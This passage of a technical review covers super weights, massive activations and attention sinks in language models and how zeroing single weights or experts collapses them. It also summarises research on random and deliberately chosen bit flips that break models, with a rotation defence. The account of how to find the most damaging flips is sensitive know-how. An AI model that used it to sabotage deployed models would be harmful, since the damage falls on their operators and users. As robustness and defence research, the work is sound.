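| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3 |

All of a model's super weights write to the same channel, except in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Most super weights are in the first few layers, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32, although the paper states that they are always in an early layer.

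Further training seems to leave super weights in place. Yu and colleagues found them at the same positions in Llama-2-7B's chat version and Mistral-7B's instruction-following version as in the base models. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, applied the same search to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model descended from Llama 2, and found two critical weights, one of them at the same position as in Llama-2-7B.

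### The replication, and why size misleads

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on ten models. They zeroed weights at published positions in five of the models and the two largest down-projection weights in the other five.

| Model | Choice of weights | Number zeroed | Perplexity | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-1B | Published | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
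| OLMo-7B | Published | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Published | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Published | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Published | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Largest | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
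| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Largest | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Largest | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Zeroing the published weights made all five models that had them collapse, while zeroing weights chosen by a different method did no harm to the other five. According to the abstract, this means that not all language models collapse when their super weights are zeroed. The experiment cannot show that, because the two groups differed in both the models and the method of choosing weights. It does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to where super weights are, which is closer to the claim in the paper's appendix. Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights reach 1.20 and OLMo-1B's only 0.83, but zeroing Qwen's did nothing. This is consistent with the formula for $y_j$, which explains the result because a large weight contributes little if the hidden unit it multiplies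 stays near zero.

At least one of the five unharmed models does have critical weights. Su and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for matching spikes and found four weights in layer 1, all attached to the same hidden unit. Zeroing them made the model write repetitive, uninformative text. For this model they report sample outputs but no perplexity figures. The samples still show that zeroing the two largest weights missed critical ones.

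Llama-3.2-3B is also fragile, in a different way. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ranked weights by the product of the weight and the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss changes when the weight changes by a small percentage. Zeroing about 1,500 weights at the extremes of this ranking, 0.5 per million, brought the model's scores close to zero on most of four tests in coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did much less damage. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing 8,000 weights chosen by the product made the model repeat "Greg" endlessly when given a word problem about a boy of that name. The model solved the problem when the same number of weights, chosen by size, were zeroed. Most of the weights chosen by the product are in the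 last layers, so they are probably not super weights of the kind Yu and colleagues described.

Two details of the replication are unclear. Subramanian and colleagues write in one passage that they chose the OLMo weights by size, but in the results and the discussion of limitations they write that the weights came from the published list. They also credit the Llama-3-8B positions to Yu and colleagues, whose 2024 list does not include that model. Neither discrepancy changes the result that the five models collapsed.

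In their replication, Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether one prompt is enough for the search. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every passage. The next most frequent did so in 63% of passages, and the list hardly changed after the first 100. The spikes therefore depend on the model rather than on a particular text. But the nine weights are spread over layers 1 to 12, while the published list has only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1. A weight can apparently cause a spike in every passage without being a known super weight, and the paper does not report what happens when the others are zeroed.

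### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and some designs add shared experts that process every token. Most of the model's weights are therefore not used for a given token, which might suggest that no single weight is indispensable.

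Su and colleagues looked first for critical experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, they recorded the largest output of each expert's down-projection. Three of the 6,144 experts stood out, with peaks of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest was 63.5. They called these three "super experts", found more in other models, and measured what happens when the model skips them:

| Model | Experts skipped | Average score | Perplexity |
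|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Skipping the same number of random experts changed the average score by at most 0.4 points. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, so random experts are a weak comparison for that model. A better comparison is ten experts in its last layer, one of them shared, whose outputs also spike. Skipping the super experts made the model repeat itself, but skipping these ten did not.

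Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1's scores fell almost to zero, although its perplexity less than doubled. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is correct, but a reasoning model has to continue its own text for thousands of tokens. On a mathematics test, the model without super experts repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit.

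Three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B together contain about 14 million weights, 0.046% of the model. To narrow the cause down further, Su and colleagues searched these experts for super weights and found one in each, all writing to channel 940. Zeroing only these three weights also produced repetitive text.

A second test identified the same three experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a report for the company Ceramic.ai, Wesel (2025) searched several open mixture-of-experts models for matching spikes. Every model had candidates, but zeroing them made only the Qwen3 model incoherent, while three others kept writing normally. When asked what to order at a noodle restaurant, the damaged Qwen3 model produced "Oh Oh" followed by rows of asterisks. Wesel generated this text at a temperature of 2.0, which makes odd output more likely. At ordinary temperatures, the damaged model often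 ended its message without writing anything. It still scored above guessing on a 570-question multiple-choice test, as the collapsed OLMo-7B did on easy science questions.

Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training is responsible. Developers usually penalize a router that sends too many tokens to the same experts. Qwen3's developers applied this penalty across a whole training batch instead of each small part of it, which allows experts to specialize more and might make some irreplaceable. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require training large models both ways.

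The three unharmed models may still have super weights. After Wesel zeroed the first candidates, some down-projections still had large spikes at their input or output, but none had both, so the search found no more candidates. Some of the original candidates had appeared only with one particular prompt and not in the average over 100 prompts. The search also looks only for single weights. If several weights in an expert contribute to the same function, zeroing one of them could be harmless even though skipping the whole expert is not. That could explain why Su and colleagues found critical experts in every mixture-of-experts model they studied.

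### Random bit flips

Faulty or manipulated memory can also change a weight by flipping one of the bits that encode it. The possible damage depends on the number format. In 8-bit storage, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. A single flip moves the number by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight with that scale, so it can't create the enormous values that a flip in float16 can.

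Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in an 8-bit copy of OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta. Each bit of the attention and feed-forward matrices had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it passed 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

An error rate of 3 in 10,000 means a great many flips. Each of OPT-125M's 12 layers has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072, which makes 84.9 million weights in all. With eight bits per weight, the expected number of flips is

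$$84{,}934{,}656 \times 8 \times 0.0003 \approx 204{,}000$$

Almost every flip changed a different weight, so each trial altered about 0.24% of these weights. In 19 out of 20 trials, the model did not collapse.

Liu and Chen replayed flips from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single flips that caused the collapse. These flips all hit weights that multiplied the same input channel. Activations in that channel reached about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error $\Delta W$ in a weight changes the output by $x\,\Delta W$, so the same error changes the output about 30 times as much in that channel.

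If single flips cause all the failures, the failure rate gives a rough count of the critical bits. With $n$ such bits, the chance of hitting at least one is $1-(1-0.0003)^n$. This equals 5.2% when $n\approx 180$, so about 180 of the 680 million bits would be critical.

Larger models had far more flips at the same error rate, but not always more failures:

| Model | Flips per trial | Perplexity over 100, in 1,000 trials | Worst perplexity |
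|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models had almost the same number of flips per trial, and one failed 34 times as often as the other.

### The worst single flips

Random trials give little information about the most damaging flip possible. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for that flip in seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They allowed only flips that kept the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. For example, flipping the sign of 0.5 gives −0.5, an ordinary value in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1.

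They measured accuracy on a four-option knowledge test and on judging whether film reviews are positive, for 14 combinations of model and test. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14. In 8-bit models, one flip in the 8-bit weights pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three needed three, five and seven flips. When flips could also hit the small sets of parameters that the 8-bit software keeps in 16-bit form, including biases and normalization gains, one flip was enough in all 14 cases.

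Incoherent output can score zero because the model's output had to match the correct answer. Guo and colleagues used 100 questions per evaluation and deliberately reported the worst case, the most damaging of three runs. But in bfloat16, they found between 7 and 62 bits per model and test that could each push accuracy below chance when flipped.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of how much the effects of single flips vary. The study took 64 bits from each of five existing search methods, 320 per model, and flipped them one at a time, restoring the model after each test.

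| Model | Perplexity of 100 or more | Perplexity of 1,000 or more | Accuracy at least halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 76 of 320 | 69 of 320 | 2 of 320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 of 320 | 3 of 320 | 3 of 320 |
| Mistral-7B | 108 of 320 | 58 of 320 | 120 of 320 |

Even most of the bits that the search methods had picked as dangerous did little harm. Gemma-2-2B was by far the least affected. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in extreme activations are part of the reason, but they have not tested this.

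In Llama-2-7B, 69 flips each raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, but only two halved accuracy. Much of this gap comes from the halving threshold. The intact model scores 47.1% on the four-option test, so even a drop to the 25% expected from guessing would not quite halve its accuracy. Mistral-7B starts at 64.1%, so the same drop would more than halve its accuracy.

A flip can also change a model's behaviour without lowering its accuracy much. After at least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B, the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, although its accuracy dropped by less than a tenth. Other flips made a model answer most questions with a line break. Flips at the same positions also damaged several image-and-text models built on these language models, which again suggests that further training leaves critical weights in the same positions.

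### Spreading the risk by rotation

Liu and Chen propose a defence that needs no training. Since the most dangerous errors are in weights that multiply an extreme channel, they mix the channels before the multiplication. Let $X$ be the input of a layer, with one row per token, and $W$ its weight matrix. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one with $QQ^\top = I$,

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The software stores $Q^\top W$ in place of $W$ and multiplies the input by $Q$ while the model runs. The output stays the same apart from rounding, but a suitable $Q$ spreads each extreme channel over many others. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels becomes $6/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.22$ in each, about as large as an ordinary activation in OPT-125M. Reproducing damage to one original weight now requires changing a whole column of stored weights. Liu and Chen found that recreating certain fatal one-bit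 errors in a rotated model required changing thousands of bits.

With rotation, none of the four models in the random-flip test failed in 1,000 trials, and the worst perplexity was 15.5. The benefit is clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without rotation. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B had failed only once each, so the absence of failures is weak evidence on its own, but their worst perplexities also fell, from 153 to 12.2 and from 934 to 6.4. An older rotation, designed for compressing models, worked equally well against random flips.

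Liu and Chen also tested deliberately chosen flips that accumulated. Without protection, 2 to 18 flips pushed perplexity past 100 in each of eight models. With their rotation, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98, while the other six models still had perplexity below 100 after 100 flips. In the four models they timed, the extra multiplication made processing a prompt 5 to 14% slower and generating each new token 0.5 to 10% slower. They tested only flips in the attention and feed-forward matrices, not in embeddings, normalization gains or the scales of the 8-bit format.

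## How one early weight affects every later layer

Llama-2-7B's super weight is in layer 1 (counting from 0). It adds little to the residual stream for most tokens, but its contribution for the first token of a text is very large and stays in the stream until nearly the end of the model.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named such values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. As a rule of thumb, they count an activation as massive if it is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median activation at the same point in the model. When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer has about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. These occur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median was about 0.2.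 The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model writes to channel 2533.

Models acquire massive activations during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked nine models of the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. None had massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model and 3,200 times the median in the largest.

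### How the first token gets its spike

What singles out the first token is its position and hardly ever its meaning. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it gives itself an attention weight of 1. Its attention output is then

$$W_O W_V\,\hat h_1$$

where $W_V$ stacks the value matrices of all heads. The softmax has dropped out, which leaves one fixed linear map for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this map turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction, the trigger direction, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly.

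In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation when placed in first position. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share was never below 98.4%. The tokens that didn't produce one were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. Tokens that produced a massive activation in first position rarely did so at later positions.

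Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way. Early attention heads give these tokens a high weight on themselves, so each is processed almost as if it were alone at the start of a text. Other locations vary by model. Llama-2-13B has massive activations only on the first token, whereas Mistral-7B also has them on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found some on words with more meaning, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models.

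Normalization gains can enlarge the channels that contribute to the spike before the vector reaches the feed-forward block. Shi and colleagues studied this step in Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears in layer 7. In earlier layers, normalization enlarged the first token about as much as the others. In layer 7, it enlarged the first token much more than the others, because that token's vector was concentrated in the channels with the largest gains. The feed-forward block then did most of the amplifying, while the gains regulated the spike's size.

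### The square law in Llama-3.2-1B

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single input channel. They gave Llama-3.2-1B short strings of random tokens and examined the input to the feed-forward block in layer 1. In one string, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and an absolute value below 2 in each of the other 2,047 channels. The next four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. The block's largest output for a first token reaches about 400.

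To check that the channel itself was responsible, they replaced the block's input with random numbers. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest of these numbers into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742.

The block's formula explains why the output is so much larger than the input. Let $x$ be the value in channel $i$. Write $G$ and $U$ for the gate and up matrices, and let $b_k$ and $c_k$ be what all the other channels contribute to hidden unit $k$. The unit's value is

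$$u_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(G_{ki}\,x+b_k)\,(U_{ki}\,x+c_k)$$

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero. As $x$ grows, the unit therefore approaches $G_{ki}U_{ki}x^2$ if $G_{ki}$ is positive, and becomes negligible if $G_{ki}$ is negative. The down-projection multiplies each hidden unit by one of its columns, $D_k$, and adds the results:

$$y \approx x^2\,y^*, \qquad y^* = \sum_{k:\;G_{ki}>0} G_{ki}\,U_{ki}\,D_k$$

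The vector $y^*$ contains only stored weights, so it is the same for every text. In principle, 8,192 columns could contribute to it. For channel 894, column 1417 accounts for 0.9998 of the energy, measured as the squared length of its term divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all terms. For an average input channel, the energy is spread over the equivalent of several hundred columns. Column 1417 has most of its weight in a few entries, and those entries determine which channels spike. This fits an earlier search by Su and colleagues, who found four critical weights in the same layer of this model, all attached to one hidden unit.

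The formula also predicts what a smaller input would do:

$$y(x/2) \approx \Big(\frac{x}{2}\Big)^2 y^* = \frac{1}{4}\,y(x)$$

Halving channel 894 from 8.8 to 4.4 would cut the output from 400 to about 100, though this drop is calculated rather than measured. Halving the one gain that scales channel 894 before this block would have the same effect.

The real reduction could be smaller, because the derivation ignores $b_k$ and $c_k$. Suppose the other channels together acted like an extra 5 units in channel 894. The output would then follow $(x+5)^2$, and halving $x$ would leave nearly half of it. One of Mao and colleagues' tests makes such an offset plausible. When they set the channel to zero for the first token, later tokens still paid it as much attention in the next layer, although a pure square law predicts no spike at all. (They measured attention over the whole range of values, and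 showed the spike itself for only a few.)

### Two accounts of the amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already derived a square law for Llama-2-7B by another route. They observed that for spiking tokens SiLU barely changes its input there, so they left it out. Each output channel $j$ is then a sum of products of two input channels, which one can write with a symmetric matrix $S_j$:

$$y_j \approx \hat h^\top S_j\,\hat h \approx \lambda_j\,(s\cdot \hat h)^2$$

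The second step works because, in each channel $j$ that spikes, $S_j$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ far larger than the rest. Its eigenvector $s$ is the trigger direction. The spiking channels share almost the same $s$, so they spike together, in nearly fixed proportions set by their values of $\lambda_j$.

Mao and colleagues object that SiLU is close to an identity function in only one of the six models they examined. They compared the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU by cosine similarity and ratio of lengths, both of which would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

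| Model | Layer | Gating channel (sign) | Main down-projection columns | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 310 (+) | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled) | 1 | 717 (+) | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 894 (+) | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 2 (−) | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 4626 (−) | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
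| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1395 (−) | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The minus sign marks models in which a strongly negative value triggers the spike. The identity assumption is clearly wrong for the two Qwen-based models (QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). The distilled DeepSeek model is fairly close to Llama-2-7B, so the count of "one of six" depends on the cutoff chosen.

The objection weakens the derivation more than its conclusion. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the identity claim for Llama-2-7B, where it roughly holds. The figures in the table also average over thousands of hidden units. SiLU can distort most of these units without affecting the spike, as long as it does not distort the few that feed the dominant columns.

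The two papers' findings also match the list of super weights. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B is in row 2533 and column 7890 of layer 1. Column 7890 is one of the two main columns in the table, and channel 2533 is one of the two with massive activations. Zeroing this weight disconnects an unusually strong hidden unit from the channel that carries its output through the model.

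### From a spike to a constant

Later blocks add values to the spiking channels that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. In Llama-2-7B, the spike enters in layer 1 and disappears in layer 30. The 29 attention blocks in between have 32 heads each, so 928 heads take their keys and values from a first token dominated by two numbers.

Normalization changes what those heads receive. Taking the average values of the two channels in Llama-2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, and ignoring the rest, the divisor is

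$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2+1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

Before applying its gains, normalization scales the two channels to 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary channel from 0.2 to 0.004. Almost nothing of the first token's meaning remains. If both spikes doubled, the two large values would stay the same and the ordinary one would shrink to 0.002. The heads therefore depend much more on the ratio between the spikes than on their size.

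In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a spiking token's normalized channels vary across texts. In Llama-2-7B, the variance was about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. They then removed the spikes while the model ran and gave the later attention blocks keys and values computed in advance from other texts. Near the end of the model, they also replaced the token's residual vector with a stored one.

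| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity with stored vectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.48 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 5.35 |

Average accuracy on eight common-sense tests changed by at most about 0.1 points in the three Llama models and fell by one point in Mistral-7B. The stored vectors for Llama-2-7B take up less than one megabyte, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the model. The spike is therefore an intermediate step in computing what are effectively fixed parameters, and changing one weight early in the model can alter all of them at once.

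Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign to the spiking channels, which brings the sum back to the ordinary range before the output layer. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block that cancels the spike has the same kind of amplifying weights as the block that created it. Large weights late in a model could therefore be part of the cancellation. OLMo-7B's super weight in layer 24 may be an example, though Yu and colleagues did not test that.

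### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

If massive activations act as constants, a model should depend on their usual values but not on their small variations from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B by overwriting the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. In Llama-2-7B this meant changing at most four numbers. The table shows average accuracy over five tests, on which guessing would give about 40%.

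| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm. The means came from a separate set of texts, so they contained no information about the text being tested.

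Replacing an activation with zero or with its average removes the same information, because either way the activation no longer varies with the input. But zeroing also removes the constant value that later layers depend on. An experiment that only zeroes the activation can't separate the effects of these two losses, and the same is true of zeroing a weight.

### What restoring the activation recovers

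The collapse after zeroing a super weight might come entirely from the loss of its massive activation. To find out, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight of Llama-7B, wrote the original massive activation back into the layer where it first appears, and tested the model again.

| Test of Llama-7B | Intact | Super weight zeroed | Zeroed, activation restored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard science questions (%) | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 |
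| Easy science questions (%) | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 |
| Science exam questions (%) | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 |
| Physical common sense (%) | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (%) | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 |
| Choosing how a passage goes on (%) | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (%) | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 |
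| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 721 |

Yu and colleagues report that the restored model recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, but that figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's score matches the intact model's to the hundredth of a point, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests, it recovers about 31%. Measured by average loss per token, the recovery is only about 10%.

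The massive activation is therefore necessary in the Llama models tested, but restoring it is not enough to repair Llama-7B, so the super weight must also act by another route. It may act through tokens that lack the massive activation, because it connects the same hidden unit to the same channel for every token. Its effect on each of these tokens would be far smaller, and the experiment does not show whether these effects add up to the remaining damage.

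Normalization is another reason to doubt that the spike's height explains the whole effect. Zeroing the super weight lowered the massive activation by 75%. If that activation were the only spike in the first token's vector, the remaining quarter would probably still dominate the other channels, so the normalized vector would change little. But if other channels also spike and keep their height, the proportions between channels change, which also changes the constant that later layers receive.

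### Models in which removal does little harm

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean tests on a wider range of models. They placed a start-of-text token before each text, as is standard for most models.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
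| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2 and Phi-2. Setting them to their mean made almost no difference in any model. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

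Subramanian and colleagues' zeroing test did not harm Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-2-9B. But Llama-3.2-3B collapses without its massive activations, so the test probably missed that model's critical weights, as it did in Llama-3.2-1B. Gemma-2-9B may actually be robust, because removing its massive activations also does little damage.

Neither the size of an activation nor the model's family predicts how much damage zeroing the activation does. Activations in the Gemma 3 models exceed the range of float16, but zeroing them ruins the 4-billion-parameter model and barely affects the 12-billion-parameter one. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing tends to do more harm where the activations appear abruptly, stay level through the middle layers and vanish abruptly at the end, but this pattern is weak and Gemma-7B is an exception.

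The test overwrites the activations only once, which may explain part of this pattern. If a model creates its whole spike in one layer, as Llama-2-7B does, no later layer restores it. Falcon-2-11B's activations rise in several steps across the middle layers, so later layers could rebuild much of what the test removed. A "harmless" result would then mean that the model can recover from losing its massive activations once, early on, not that it can do without them.

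### Attention sinks as the link to damage

The usual explanation for how a constant on one token affects all the others is the attention sink, a token that draws much of the attention regardless of its meaning. The first token has nearly the same normalized vector in every text, so each head's key for it is also nearly the same across texts. In Llama-type models, Chen and colleagues found that the sink's key had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the queries of ordinary tokens, compared with about −0.2 for ordinary keys. The first token therefore tends to get a high attention score from any query, although its value vector is close to zero.

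This combination lets a head output almost nothing. Attention weights must total 1, so a head must attend to some tokens even when its output isn't useful. Suppose it gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a value of zero and 10% to other tokens. If the sink disappears and the remaining weights scale up proportionally to total 1, the head's output becomes ten times as large. A similar change in hundreds of heads would disturb every token of the text.

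Several experiments confirm that massive activations help to create sinks in trained models:

- In Llama-3-8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The massive activations did not form, and no sinks appeared in any layer.
- Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token in Llama-3.2-1B. With values of −2.5 or more, the first token kept about 89% of the attention in the next layer. At −7.5 and below, its share fell to about 46%, which left other tokens with roughly five times as much as before.
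- In GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes zeroing the three columns of each key matrix that receive the massive activations. Average attention to the first token fell from 56% to 37%. Zeroing three random columns had no effect.

It is also well established that losing a sink can ruin a language model. To save memory, software can keep only the keys and values of recent tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the software drops the first few tokens, and keeping four of them prevents the jump. The model must need these tokens for something other than their meaning, which is usually irrelevant by then.

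Researchers disagree about what the attention sink does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that setting the sink's value vector to zero in a small trained network left the error at 0.019, while sending its attention to other tokens raised the error to 0.144. This supports the idea that the sink only absorbs surplus attention. But *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that perplexity rose steadily as the first token's value vector was shrunk in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It argues that the sink's value opposes the direction of ordinary tokens' values and so suppresses weak, noisy contributions. Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise found that sinks add nearly the same vector to every token's attention output, as a bias would. Even a short vector can matter when it gets most of the weight in many heads, so a result from a small network need not carry over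 to Llama.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks need massive activations. Shi and colleagues regard sinks as a consequence of massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, challenges this with an experiment that suppressed massive activations entirely. The sinks came back when the experimenters also removed the sink token's value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. When they counted the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the share of heads that formed sinks by their measure fell from 46% to 13%, while the largest activation grew from 3,818 to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. Certain normalization designs keep the sinks without the massive activations.

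Removing attention sinks does little or no harm to some models. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the most-attended position in each head of image generators, in one layer or in three, did not measurably change scores for image quality or for how well the image matched the prompt. Removing the top five positions lowered one preference score by 0.002. These models build an image over many steps instead of writing text from left to right, so they may have less need for a fixed position that absorbs attention.

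For super weights, the restored-activation test limits how much of the damage sinks can explain. Restoring the massive activation should also return the first token's keys and values to nearly normal, which should bring back the sinks. Yet Llama-7B's perplexity stayed at 721. Yu and colleagues did not report the attention weights in that test, so the sinks may have recovered only in part. If they did recover, most of the remaining damage must have another cause.

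## Embedding rows and the output layer

Normalization gains and super weights act on every token. The input embedding and the output layer each have one row per vocabulary token. Changing an input row affects the model only when that token occurs in the text, while changing an output row can affect the predicted probabilities at every position, because the softmax normalizes over the whole vocabulary.

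### Changing an input row

Changing the input row of token $v$ does not affect the model's predictions on texts without $v$. In a text that contains $v$, only the predictions from its first occurrence onwards can change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Damaging the row of a rare surname would therefore leave the predictions on nearly all texts unchanged.

A few tokens appear in almost every prompt, such as the start-of-text token and line breaks. Chat models also use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. Changing the embedding row for one of these tokens in Llama-2-7B would alter only 4,096 numbers but affect most conversations.

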